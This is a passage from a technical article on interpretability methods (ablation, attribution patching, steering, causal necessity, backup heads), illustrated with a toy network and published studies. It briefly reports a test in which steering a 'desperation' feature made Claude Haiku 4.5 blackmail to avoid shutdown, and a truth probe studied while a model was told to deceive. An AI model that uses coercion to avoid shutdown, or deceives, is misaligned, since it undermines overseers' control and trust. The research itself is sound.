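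Jiang then used INLP to erase whole subspaces. Deleting one direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9% on the odd-or-even task and a permutation-tracking task. Erasing the subspace removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 3.9%. Representations that had looked like C were therefore necessary for the task.

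Some of these erasures were incomplete, with new probes still doing better than chance when the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions. There was also one opposite exception, a Mamba network in which erasing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance but did not affect performance. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so the network may have stored the quantity in a nonlinear form.

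A large drop in accuracy can also mislead, because it shows that later layers depend on the deleted directions, not that the information has gone. In a task that required counting nested brackets, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. Similarly, in the four-part example, when A and B are both zero, X can still be read from C, but the output is always 0.

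Experiments suggest that language models often carry the same information in several places. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a single direction reliably changes the language a model writes in, but removing that direction does not erase the language's identity. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), newly trained probes still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy after whole subspaces associated with it were removed.

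Single neurons can be as misleading as single axes. Saha and colleagues also ran ablations on their tanh networks, which learned 11 tasks at once. When they assigned units to the two unrelated tasks by fractional task variance and ablated each group, the index was 0.00, because the collateral damage outweighed any selective effect. The best reassignment of units they found raised it only to 0.08. Allowing a rotation of the activity raised it to 0.37, and allowing a general invertible map raised it to 0.47. For pairs of tasks that share computation, the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings, which is further evidence that the method does not create separations where none exist.

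### Features of a truth probe

A probe's direction can also be divided into smaller components, which may not matter equally. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to deceive and had it answer "True" or "False". Removing the probe's whole direction from layer 20 changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affects behaviour. They wanted to know which of the 16,384 features in a sparse autoencoder account for this effect.

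The features were ranked by how closely their directions align with the probe's, and separately by a gradient-based estimate of how much a tiny change in each feature would move the logit difference between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists had only 12 features in common. Ablating shared features changed 13% of answers with a set of 16 features and 27% with a set of 54. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still gave a valid answer in every case.

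A further comparison used sets of 16 features and averaged over five repetitions:

| Features ablated | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as far as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. This would be expected if some of the probe-aligned features resemble C. However, the comparison favoured the shared features, because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly by the gradient of the same logit difference that determines the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller, with shared features changing 12.2%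 of answers and probe-only features changing 8.5%.

The gradient can't be the whole explanation, since the features with the highest gradients did no better than the most aligned ones. The most effective set was chosen without gradients, by a procedure that looked for the features contributing most to the probe's reading, based on both their alignment and how strongly they were active. A feature that is well aligned but rarely active explains little of the variation in that reading. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from ranking features by their weights alone, and would shrink with a better measure of what the probe reads.

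It is also unclear what the shared features contribute. In one test on 800 statements, ablating them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a causal role. But features that push the answer towards "True" by nearly the same amount for every statement would produce the same pattern. Such features would resemble D more than features that carry information about truth. Replacing the features with their average values instead of removing them would help distinguish these possibilities.

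The effect reached 31% with 96 shared features removed but fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the last features removed had been pushing the answer in the opposite direction. All of these results come from one layer of one model and one autoencoder.

None of the ablations shows that the model does not read the probe-only features, because other features may carry the same signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes this problem in another experiment on truth. After the relevant directions were ablated at layer 24 of a model, new probes could still distinguish true from false with a score of 0.91 to 1.00. The paper therefore treats the lack of an effect on behaviour as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the model ignores the information.

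### Low-variance parts that the network needs

Conversely, a network can depend on something that explains very little variance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a company study of how far transformers can be compressed, reports a case in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Salfati used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and kept only the leading directions of the residual stream in blocks 3 to 8. Salfati scored the model's behaviour by *perplexity*, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. A model with a perplexity of 47 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

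| Directions kept | Variance of the activations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Removing even the last 0.1% of the variance, which is spread across 512 directions, tripled the perplexity. These directions are clearly necessary as a group, at least when nothing replaces them.

Salfati tested whether the eight leading directions were sufficient, not whether they were necessary, so the table does not show that they are unimportant. The experiment also altered several blocks at once, so errors could accumulate, and the perplexities come from only 16 samples of text.

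Salfati's explanation is less convincing than the measurements. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to it, reports that sensitivity is roughly the same in all 768 directions, and infers that importance must be spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, this formula makes importance exactly as concentrated as variance, so keeping eight directions should have preserved most of the model's performance.

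Independent work gives a better reason to expect a gap. In *Representation biases* (2025), a network learned to output two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. Its last layer used both in the same way, for simple linear classification, but the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before it and the hard feature only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) had earlier found such biases and, in some cases, confirmed by intervention that the network used the representations.

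A direction can explain most of the variance of a layer's activations without having a larger effect on the result, because the next layer can scale it down. Suppose one direction takes the values 10 and −10 equally often, and the next layer multiplies it by 0.1. A second, independent direction takes the values 1 and −1 equally often, and the next layer multiplies it by 1. Their variances are 100 and 1, so the first direction explains 99% of the variance of the activations. But both contribute either 1 or −1 to the result, so each explains half of the result's variance. Measuring these contributions instead of the raw activations removes the discrepancy.

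It does not help with a component like D, which contributes nothing to variance on any scale. The closest counterpart in language models is the *massive activation*, a single entry of the residual stream that is far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in two LLaMA2 models, these entries vary much less across texts, relative to their average, than other activations do. Setting a handful of them to zero severely damaged the models, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference. The paper describes them as "fixed but important biases". *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B, the whole vector at a token with a massive activation points in nearly the same direction whatever the input, and continues to do so in later layers.

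Massive activations may also explain some of Salfati's results. They typically occur at only a few tokens, such as the first in a text. An entry that is 1,000 at the first token of every text and close to 0 everywhere else has no variance across texts at a given position, but a very large variance across all tokens. The leading directions of PCA on the pooled tokens would separate the first token from the others, and the differences that help to predict the next word would be in the small remaining share of the variance. This would fit Salfati's finding that two directions account for 90% of the variance after block 3, but Salfati did not test this explanation.

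### A precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists encountered the same problem when studying decisions. In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and report it with an eye movement. They recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity builds up gradually as if the neurons were accumulating evidence.

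They related this activity to the decisions using *choice probability*, which measures how well a neuron's activity predicts the animal's choice beyond what the stimulus predicts. A value of 0.5 means no relationship. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP, so LIP seemed much more closely involved in the decision.

They then silenced each area temporarily with a drug. Silencing MT reduced the monkeys' ability to discriminate the directions by 68.5%. Silencing LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant over 21 sessions. The drug had clearly worked in LIP. Neurons near the injection fell silent, and in another task, where the monkeys could freely choose either of two targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often.

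LIP could be like C and reflect a decision made elsewhere, or like A and do work that other areas can also do. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation. Performance did not recover within or across sessions, and placing both targets on the affected side, to limit help from the other hemisphere, made no clear difference. They still acknowledged that parallel processing in other areas might make LIP unnecessary for these tasks.

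Later experiments made that possibility more plausible. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* describes tests on four monkeys in which silencing the region did impair decisions, but the animals compensated on two time scales. A trained network with fixed weights can't relearn a task between sessions, but it can still compensate within a single run if later components offset part of the loss.

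## Sensitivity and what it leaves open

An ablation needs a separate run of the network for every component and every input. *Sensitivity* takes less compute to measure. It is how much the behaviour score changes when a component changes slightly, or when a researcher pushes it in a chosen direction. In the four-part example, sensitivity correctly indicates that C has no effect on the output and that the output needs D, even though D explains none of the output's variance. It is much less reliable for A and B.

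### Gradients and linear estimates

The calculations below use the input X = +1, for which the behaviour score is simply Y. The *gradient* of Y with respect to a component is the rate at which Y changes per unit of change in that component. For A it is

∂Y/∂A = 2D × (1 − tanh²(2(A + B)))

With A, B and D all equal to 1, this comes to about 0.0027. B has the same gradient, C has a gradient of 0, and D has a gradient of tanh(4), or 0.9993, although D never varies. A's gradient is tiny because the tanh is *saturated*, meaning that its curve is almost flat at 4, so a slight change in A barely affects the output.

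*Gradient times activation* multiplies the gradient by the component's current value to give a linear estimate of how much Y would fall if the component were zero. The estimate for D is exact because Y is proportional to D. The estimate for A is 0.0027, but setting A to zero lowers Y by 0.035, thirteen times as much.

*Attribution patching* is the same kind of estimate for an activation patch. If x is the present input and x′ the contrasting one, then

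estimated effect of patching A = (A(x′) − A(x)) × ∂Y/∂A

with the gradient taken at x. If the contrasting input is X = −1, A changes by −2 and the estimated effect is −0.0054. In the real patch, A is −1 while B is still 1, so they cancel and Y falls to 0. The real effect is −0.9993, and the estimate captures about half a percent of it.

*Integrated gradients* moves the components in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. It averages each component's gradient along the way, instead of using the slope at a single point, and multiplies that average by the distance the component moved. Suppose A and B start at zero and D stays at 1. The slope is steep at first and then flattens out, and A and B each get a credit of 0.4997. The credits add up to 0.9993, the whole change in Y, because the integral of a function's gradient along a path equals the change in the function.

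In practice, researchers average over a handful of points, and the result depends on where those points are. Five points at the ends of five equal steps give A a credit of only 0.30, because they miss the steep beginning. Five points in the middle of the steps give 0.4996. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses midpoints because they are more accurate and need no extra computation.

| Measure, at X = +1 | A and B, each | C | D |
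|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0027 | 0 | 0.9993 |
| Attribution patching, contrast X = −1 | −0.0054 | 0 | 0 |
| Real patch, contrast X = −1 | −0.9993 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from zero, D held at 1 | 0.4997 | 0 | not scored |
| Integrated gradients from zero, D included | 0.086 | 0 | 0.827 |
| Real change when the component is zero | −0.035 | 0 | −0.9993 |

The credits also depend on the baseline. If D starts at zero along with the others, most of the credit given to A and B shifts to D. With either baseline, A's credit differs from the effect of removing A, because integrated gradients divides up a change in which A and B move together, while ablation changes only A.

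*Steering* is a larger, more deliberate change to the activations. The researcher adds a multiple of a direction to them, or scales a feature up or down, and observes what the model does. For example, adding −4 to A makes A + B equal −2, which reverses the sign of the output.

### From sensitivity to dependence

It is tempting to argue that the output is sensitive to a component, so the behaviour depends on it. Written out in full, the argument needs several premises:

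1. The output changes when the component changes slightly or someone pushes it.
2. The effect of this change indicates what removing the component would do.
3. The influence that the push reveals is one that the network uses in its ordinary runs.
4. The average effect over many inputs describes the individual inputs.
5. The push leaves the network in a state that resembles its ordinary ones.

The conclusion is that the behaviour would fail without the component. A sensitivity measurement establishes only the first premise.

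When a network is strongly nonlinear, the effect of slightly changing a component is a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with real patches in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest real effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of real effects. In GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect of one attention head, which helps the model detect that a name has occurred twice, by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 estimates would have missed it.

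A component can also have no effect in the ordinary run but change the output when its value is altered. Suppose the four-part network had a fifth component, E, which is 0 on every input, with 4E added inside the tanh. Setting E to −2 would reverse the output, but removing E would change nothing, since it is already 0.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary notes, describes a similar case involving a "desperation" feature. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a scenario in which it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses, but amplifying this feature made it blackmail. That is good evidence that the feature can produce blackmail, but it can't show that the feature is necessary for the model's ordinary behaviour in this scenario, because the model ordinarily refuses.

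The same note describes a feature that affects the answer to one prompt but not another. When a model was asked the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to represent "green" were active. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second did nothing. The second feature turned out to connect to later features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When the prompt asked for the code for green, inhibiting it changed the answer to the code for blue. Showing that a feature can steer a model on some prompt therefore does not show that the model uses it on the prompt being studied.

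Averaging effects over prompts can also hide differences between components. For example, one attention head might add 0.1 to the logit difference on every prompt, a second might add 10 on one prompt in a hundred and nothing on the rest, and a third might add 0.1 on half of the prompts and subtract 0.1 on the others. All three have an average absolute effect of 0.1. Averaging the signed effects instead would give the third head an average of zero. D would also average to zero if the score were Y, because its gradient is 0.9993 when X is +1 and −0.9993 when X is −1.

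Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, take absolute values before averaging their estimates, so that opposite effects don't cancel. They also found some components that mattered only for a single prompt, such as one containing a particular name. Averaging over many prompts makes these components look unimportant.

Finally, a strong push can take the network outside its normal range. Adding −4 to A gives it a value of −3, but A is only ever 1 or −1. A real network's response to such a value may reflect damage more than its normal workings. *MIB* mentions several studies that favour patching because it uses only values that the component takes on real inputs. But a patch can still create a combination that never occurs, such as A = −1 with B = 1. Tests of unrelated abilities can detect some of the damage. Anthropic has used two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and PubMedQA, to check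 for side effects of steering.

### Screening many components

Sensitivity measures are still useful, mainly because patching every component would take too much computation. Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, so patching them one at a time would take 2.7 billion runs.

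Researchers therefore use the estimates as a screen. They rank the components by estimated effect and run real patches from the top of the list down. These patches expose estimates that are much too high, but estimates that are much too low do more harm, because those components end up far down the list and never get a real patch.

To limit this risk, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components outside the top of the list. For each component, they compare the average effect of subsets that include it with that of subsets that leave it out. This gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the screen could have missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up. In the four-part example they don't, because removing A and B together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

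Zhang and Wang instead try to predict which estimates are wrong. A linear estimate ignores the curvature of the output, so they calculate the leading term that it leaves out and divide this by the estimate itself. With δ for the size of the patch and Y″ for the second derivative of Y with respect to the component,

reliability score = |δ²Y″| / (2 × |estimate|)

A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad.

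The score for A in the example is 4.0, a clear warning, but adding the missing term only changes the estimate from −0.0054 to −0.027, still far from −0.9993. The patch crosses the steep middle of the tanh, and the curve at the starting point gives little sign of that steepness. Zhang and Wang handle such cases by splitting the patch into several smaller steps and correcting the estimate at each. On Pythia-410M's hardest task, a single correction increased the error from 22% to 47%, while five smaller steps reduced it to 18%.

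Actually patching a few components can also improve the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on patching the components with the largest estimates. For average effects over many factual prompts, corrections learned from other prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%. They caution that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee that a circuit built from them is faithful.

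### AtP* and EAP-IG

Kramár and colleagues' AtP* fixes two faults in attribution patching. The first is saturation in attention heads. A head uses a softmax to divide its attention among earlier tokens. If one token already gets nearly all of it, a slight change in the head's inputs makes almost no difference, as with A. AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched input and uses a linear estimate only for what comes after it. In the four-part example, the equivalent step of recomputing the tanh would give the right answer for A.

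The other fault is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 1.00 directly but lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its real effect is 0.10. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect part by 10%, the total comes out as 0.01, a tenth of the real effect. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. A neuron whose effects cancel in the full calculation will usually get a large estimate in some of these passes.

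In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, these repairs reduced the number of important components that the screen missed. Most of the gain for attention heads came from recomputing the softmax. The repair for cancellation helped less over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons in that setting. They tested how well the method ranks components, but not whether it estimates the sizes of their effects correctly.

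Zhang and Wang consider such repairs incomplete because they correct only the first nonlinear step after the component. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Much of the error must therefore arise further downstream.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each *edge*, a connection from one component to another. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) combines EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. EAP-IG blends the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in five different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. This also makes it possible to use KL divergence from the intact model as the behaviour score. Ordinary EAP would give every edge a value of zero with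 this score, because on the clean prompt both the divergence and its gradient are zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. Its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and on some tasks far more so. Its estimates of individual effects were not consistently more accurate, but it did better at small circuit sizes because it ranked the few most important edges more accurately. In one task, *indirect object identification* (IOI), the model reads that one of two named people gave something away and must name the other as the recipient. Circuits based on real patches recovered over 80% of the model's performance on IOI, while those from EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference as the score levelled off at about 60%.

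On the MIB benchmark, EAP-IG had the best average results of the methods tested, and it sometimes did better than real patching. MIB measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model's behaviour, with 0 as a perfect match. On the IOI task, real patching of edges scored 0.02 for GPT-2 but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.03. One possible reason is that real patching is slow, so it was run on fewer examples. Another is that all of these methods score each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many edges are missing at once.

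The best entries in a later competition on the same benchmark mostly built on EAP-type scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports strong results from averaging several methods and from discarding edges whose scores change sign between samples. AtP* does not appear in the main results of either MIB or the competition, so those results don't show how it compares. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

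Newer methods have challenged it. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients from paraphrases of the same prompt and needs no contrasting prompt. Its method matched or exceeded the EAP family on 12 tasks in two small models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduced GIM to correct for the way softmax redistributes attention, which can make the gradient vanish for an influential attention score. GIM did very well at finding circuits, but when Zhang and Wang used it to estimate the effects of single heads, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. A high rank on a circuit benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method's individual scores are accurate.

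### Steering a refusal feature

In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel and colleagues use steering to explain a specific behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their multiple-choice questions, which had two possible answers each. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

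The model still seemed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, since a feature that normally marks correct answers was more active on the right option in 93% of cases. But the attention heads that usually carry the right answer forward no longer attended to it reliably. Goel and colleagues traced this to a feature that is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. Negative steering on that feature alone restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only the input that some middle-layer heads use to compute where to attend had the same effect.

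This is stronger evidence than a high gradient would be, because the push was large enough to change the model's answers, reversed the behaviour under study, and worked when confined to the proposed route. The result strongly suggests that the refusal feature helps to cause the wrong answers. It also supports a claim close to necessity, since pushing the feature down removed most of the effect of the harmful framing.

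However, negative steering can push a feature below its inactive value instead of just removing it. The model may then choose correctly because of this opposite push and not because the refusal signal is missing. Setting the feature to zero, or to its average value on the harmless questions, would distinguish these explanations. Steering other features equally hard would show whether the improvement is specific to this one. To test sufficiency, one could add the feature on the harmless questions and see whether accuracy falls.

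It is also unclear how far the model was deliberately withholding answers. With two options, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so 48.1% looks more like confusion than a consistent choice of the wrong answer. This fits Goel and colleagues' finding that attention to the two options had become similar.

The harm-detection features in the proposed mechanism gave less clear results. Turning such a feature down on the right answer did not reliably restore accuracy, but turning it up on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. The second result shows that the feature can influence the model's choice. The first is consistent with this, because the harm signal may be spread across many layers, so that other features carry it when one is suppressed.

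## Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour would fail without it. Courts apply the same idea, called the but-for test, when they ask whether an accident would have happened if the driver had not been speeding. A court has to imagine the answer, but a researcher can remove the component and run the network again.

The bare claim "A is necessary" still leaves out four details. It should name the component or set removed, the inputs, the background (which other components were working at the time) and the contrast (the value that took the component's place). Suppose that in the four-part example the behaviour counts as present when the score is at least 0.9. With zero as the replacement value, the scores are:

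| Removed | Score | Share of the intact score lost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.964 | 3.5% |
| C | 0.9993 | 0% |
| D | 0 | 100% |
| A and C | 0.964 | 3.5% |
| A and B | 0 | 100% |
| A, B and C | 0 | 100% |

A and B are necessary as a pair, but neither is necessary by itself. C is not necessary, and removing it along with other components never does further damage. Whether A is necessary depends on the background, because A becomes necessary once B is gone. It also depends on the contrast, because a replacement value of −1 would make A cancel B, and A would look necessary even with B in place.

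Whether a component is necessary can depend on the input. Suppose that B has a value of 0 on 2% of inputs. On those inputs, the output depends entirely on A. On the rest, removing A still lowers the score by only 3.5%. The average score without A is 0.945, so A is not necessary on average, even though the behaviour fails completely without it on 2% of inputs.

Removing A and B together lowers the score by 0.9993, about 14 times the sum of the two separate losses. The excess over that sum, 0.929, is an *interaction*, an effect of the pair rather than of either component alone. C is a bystander because it has no interaction with any other component.

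The 3.5% loss from removing A alone, which distinguishes A from C, exists only because the tanh is not perfectly flat. Suppose the network instead used a function that cuts off values below −1 and above 1. A and C would then have the same activity on every input, and both would have zero gradient and zero effect when ablated alone. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that such cases exist, so no score based only on these three measurements of the intact network can always tell a backup from an irrelevant component. Removing B first does tell them apart, because the output then depends on A but still not on C.

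A set is *sufficient* if the behaviour persists when a researcher keeps that set and ablates everything else. In the example, A and D together score 0.964, and so do B and D. A alone scores 0, because the output is zero when D is zero. A is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient by itself, even though the network uses it on every input.

### AND and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show how a component can be necessary or sufficient without being both. An AND gate needs both of its inputs, while an OR gate needs only one. The four-part network contains both kinds of gate, since its output needs D and at least one of A and B.

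When a researcher patches one input of a gate at a time, noising (a corrupted value in a clean run) and denoising (the reverse) give opposite results:

| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | breaks the behaviour | restores nothing, because the other input is still corrupted |
| OR | has no effect, because the other input is still clean | restores the behaviour |

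Noising therefore reveals both inputs of an AND gate and misses those of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse. In the example, suppose the corrupted value of A and B is zero and D stays at 1. Noising A lowers the score only to 0.964. Denoising A while B stays at zero raises the score from 0 to 0.964. If D is also at zero, denoising A does not raise the score.

Denoising can also make a late component look like the whole mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its value from the clean run already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone does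 not restore it, because "Peace" is still missing. The sufficiency of a late component is therefore not evidence that earlier components are unimportant.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues classify the connections in a circuit by whether noising, denoising or both select them. Connections that only noising selects count as AND, and those that only denoising selects count as OR. Those that both select count as ADDER, meaning that their effects add up.

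They checked these labels by removing one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is nearly true by definition, since noising had already failed to detect those connections.

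The labels also depend on the experimental setup. If noising selects many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND, so Chen and colleagues select about the same number with each method. The replacement value matters too. A and B form an OR gate under zero ablation, but if the patch comes from the opposite input, each accounts for half of the change and they look like an ADDER.

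Removing every possible combination of components would make such shortcuts unnecessary, but the number of combinations grows too quickly. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

### Causes that the but-for test misses

Philosophers call this problem *overdetermination*, in which an effect has several causes, each enough on its own to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Without Suzy's rock, Billy's would still have broken the bottle, and vice versa, so by the but-for test neither rock was a cause. Mueller's counterpart in a network is a pair of neurons whose combined effect levels off, as A and B's does.

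In *preemption*, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. Mueller classes backup attention heads as preemption because they take over only when the main heads are missing. Preemption is easier to detect than simultaneous causes because a researcher can remove the components already found and search again. With simultaneous causes, nothing indicates where to start. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect of its own.

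Other definitions of causation handle these cases better. In 1965 the philosopher John Mackie proposed that what we call a cause is usually an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A is an INUS condition because A and D are sufficient together, but D alone is not. The pair is unnecessary, since B and D are also sufficient together. C is not an INUS condition, because any sufficient set that contains it would still be sufficient without it.

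The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl apply the but-for test after changing or fixing other parts of the system. In their original definition of *actual causation*, A is a cause because the output depends on it once B is set to zero. Halpern's later version allows other variables to be fixed only at their actual values. Under that version, A and B are each part of a single joint cause.

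Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, show how fixing other variables helps find causes that the but-for test misses. A bank checks the credit of male loan applicants only and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, so her gender fails the but-for test. But Alice did not fail a credit check, and if we hold that fact fixed, she would have got the loan as a man, so her gender was the cause. A researcher can do the same in a network by removing a component while holding its possible backups at the values they had in the intact run.

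Chockler and Halpern's *degree of responsibility*, which Urbaniak and colleagues also describe, gives each candidate cause a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. D's responsibility is 1, because the output already depends on it. A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2, because the output depends on either one only after the other changes. C's responsibility is 0, because no change to the other components makes the output depend on it.

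Pearl's *probability of necessity* and *probability of sufficiency* treat necessity and sufficiency as frequencies. Among cases where the component and the behaviour are both present, the probability of necessity is the fraction in which the behaviour would have failed without the component. For A it is 0% in the original example and 2% when B is inactive on one input in fifty. Among cases where both the component and the behaviour are absent, the probability of sufficiency is the fraction in which adding the component would have produced the behaviour. Ordinary runs of a network contain no such cases, so the experimenter has to create them, as in denoising. If A and B start at zero and D at 1, A's probability of sufficiency is 100%. Neither probability resolves Alice's case, because their definitions don't involve holding anything fixed.

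### From "not necessary" to "plays no part"

A component may contribute to a model's behaviour even if ablating it leaves the measured score unchanged. Another component may carry the same signal, or a later one may compensate for the loss. The ablated component's direct and indirect effects may also cancel out, or the score may be too coarse to show the change.

A component can also be important for producing a feature that the output needs and still have no measurable effect on the output, because counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducks because of the boulder, and he survives because he ducks, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

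Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for succession, the step from one item in a sequence to the next, but nothing that explained how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the search using the feature's activity instead of the behaviour score, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing lists. This is only one case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand, but it shows that a search based on the output can miss the steps that build an important feature.

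We know that C plays no part in the example because removing it makes no difference, whichever other components are missing. Experiments on a real network can test only some combinations of missing components, so a claim that a component plays no part is always more tentative than a claim that removing it did no harm.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model is in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three *name mover* heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Earlier work on the circuit also identified eight backup name movers, which take over this role when the name movers are ablated.

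Gong and colleagues measured how much the backups compensate. In the intact model, the logit difference between the two names was 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered it by only 11%, to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the effects of removing each group alone, added together.

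To test whether the backups caused the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their intact values, the equivalent of holding Alice's credit check fixed. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for part of the recovery. This drop is smaller than the 1.11 rise in the backups' direct contribution, perhaps because later components offset some of the loss.

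Gong and colleagues also developed a method for finding backups called conditional co-ablation. It measures the effect of ablating each remaining head with the name movers in place and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model, a version of AtP*. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output, the figure for conditional co-ablation fell to 40%, no better than chance. The growth therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

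The method needs a set of main components to remove first. In the sharp cut-off version of the example, it would identify A as B's backup, but only if someone already had a reason to remove B. Evidence from outside this circuit is also weaker. In 12 tests on four kinds of attention head, the ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

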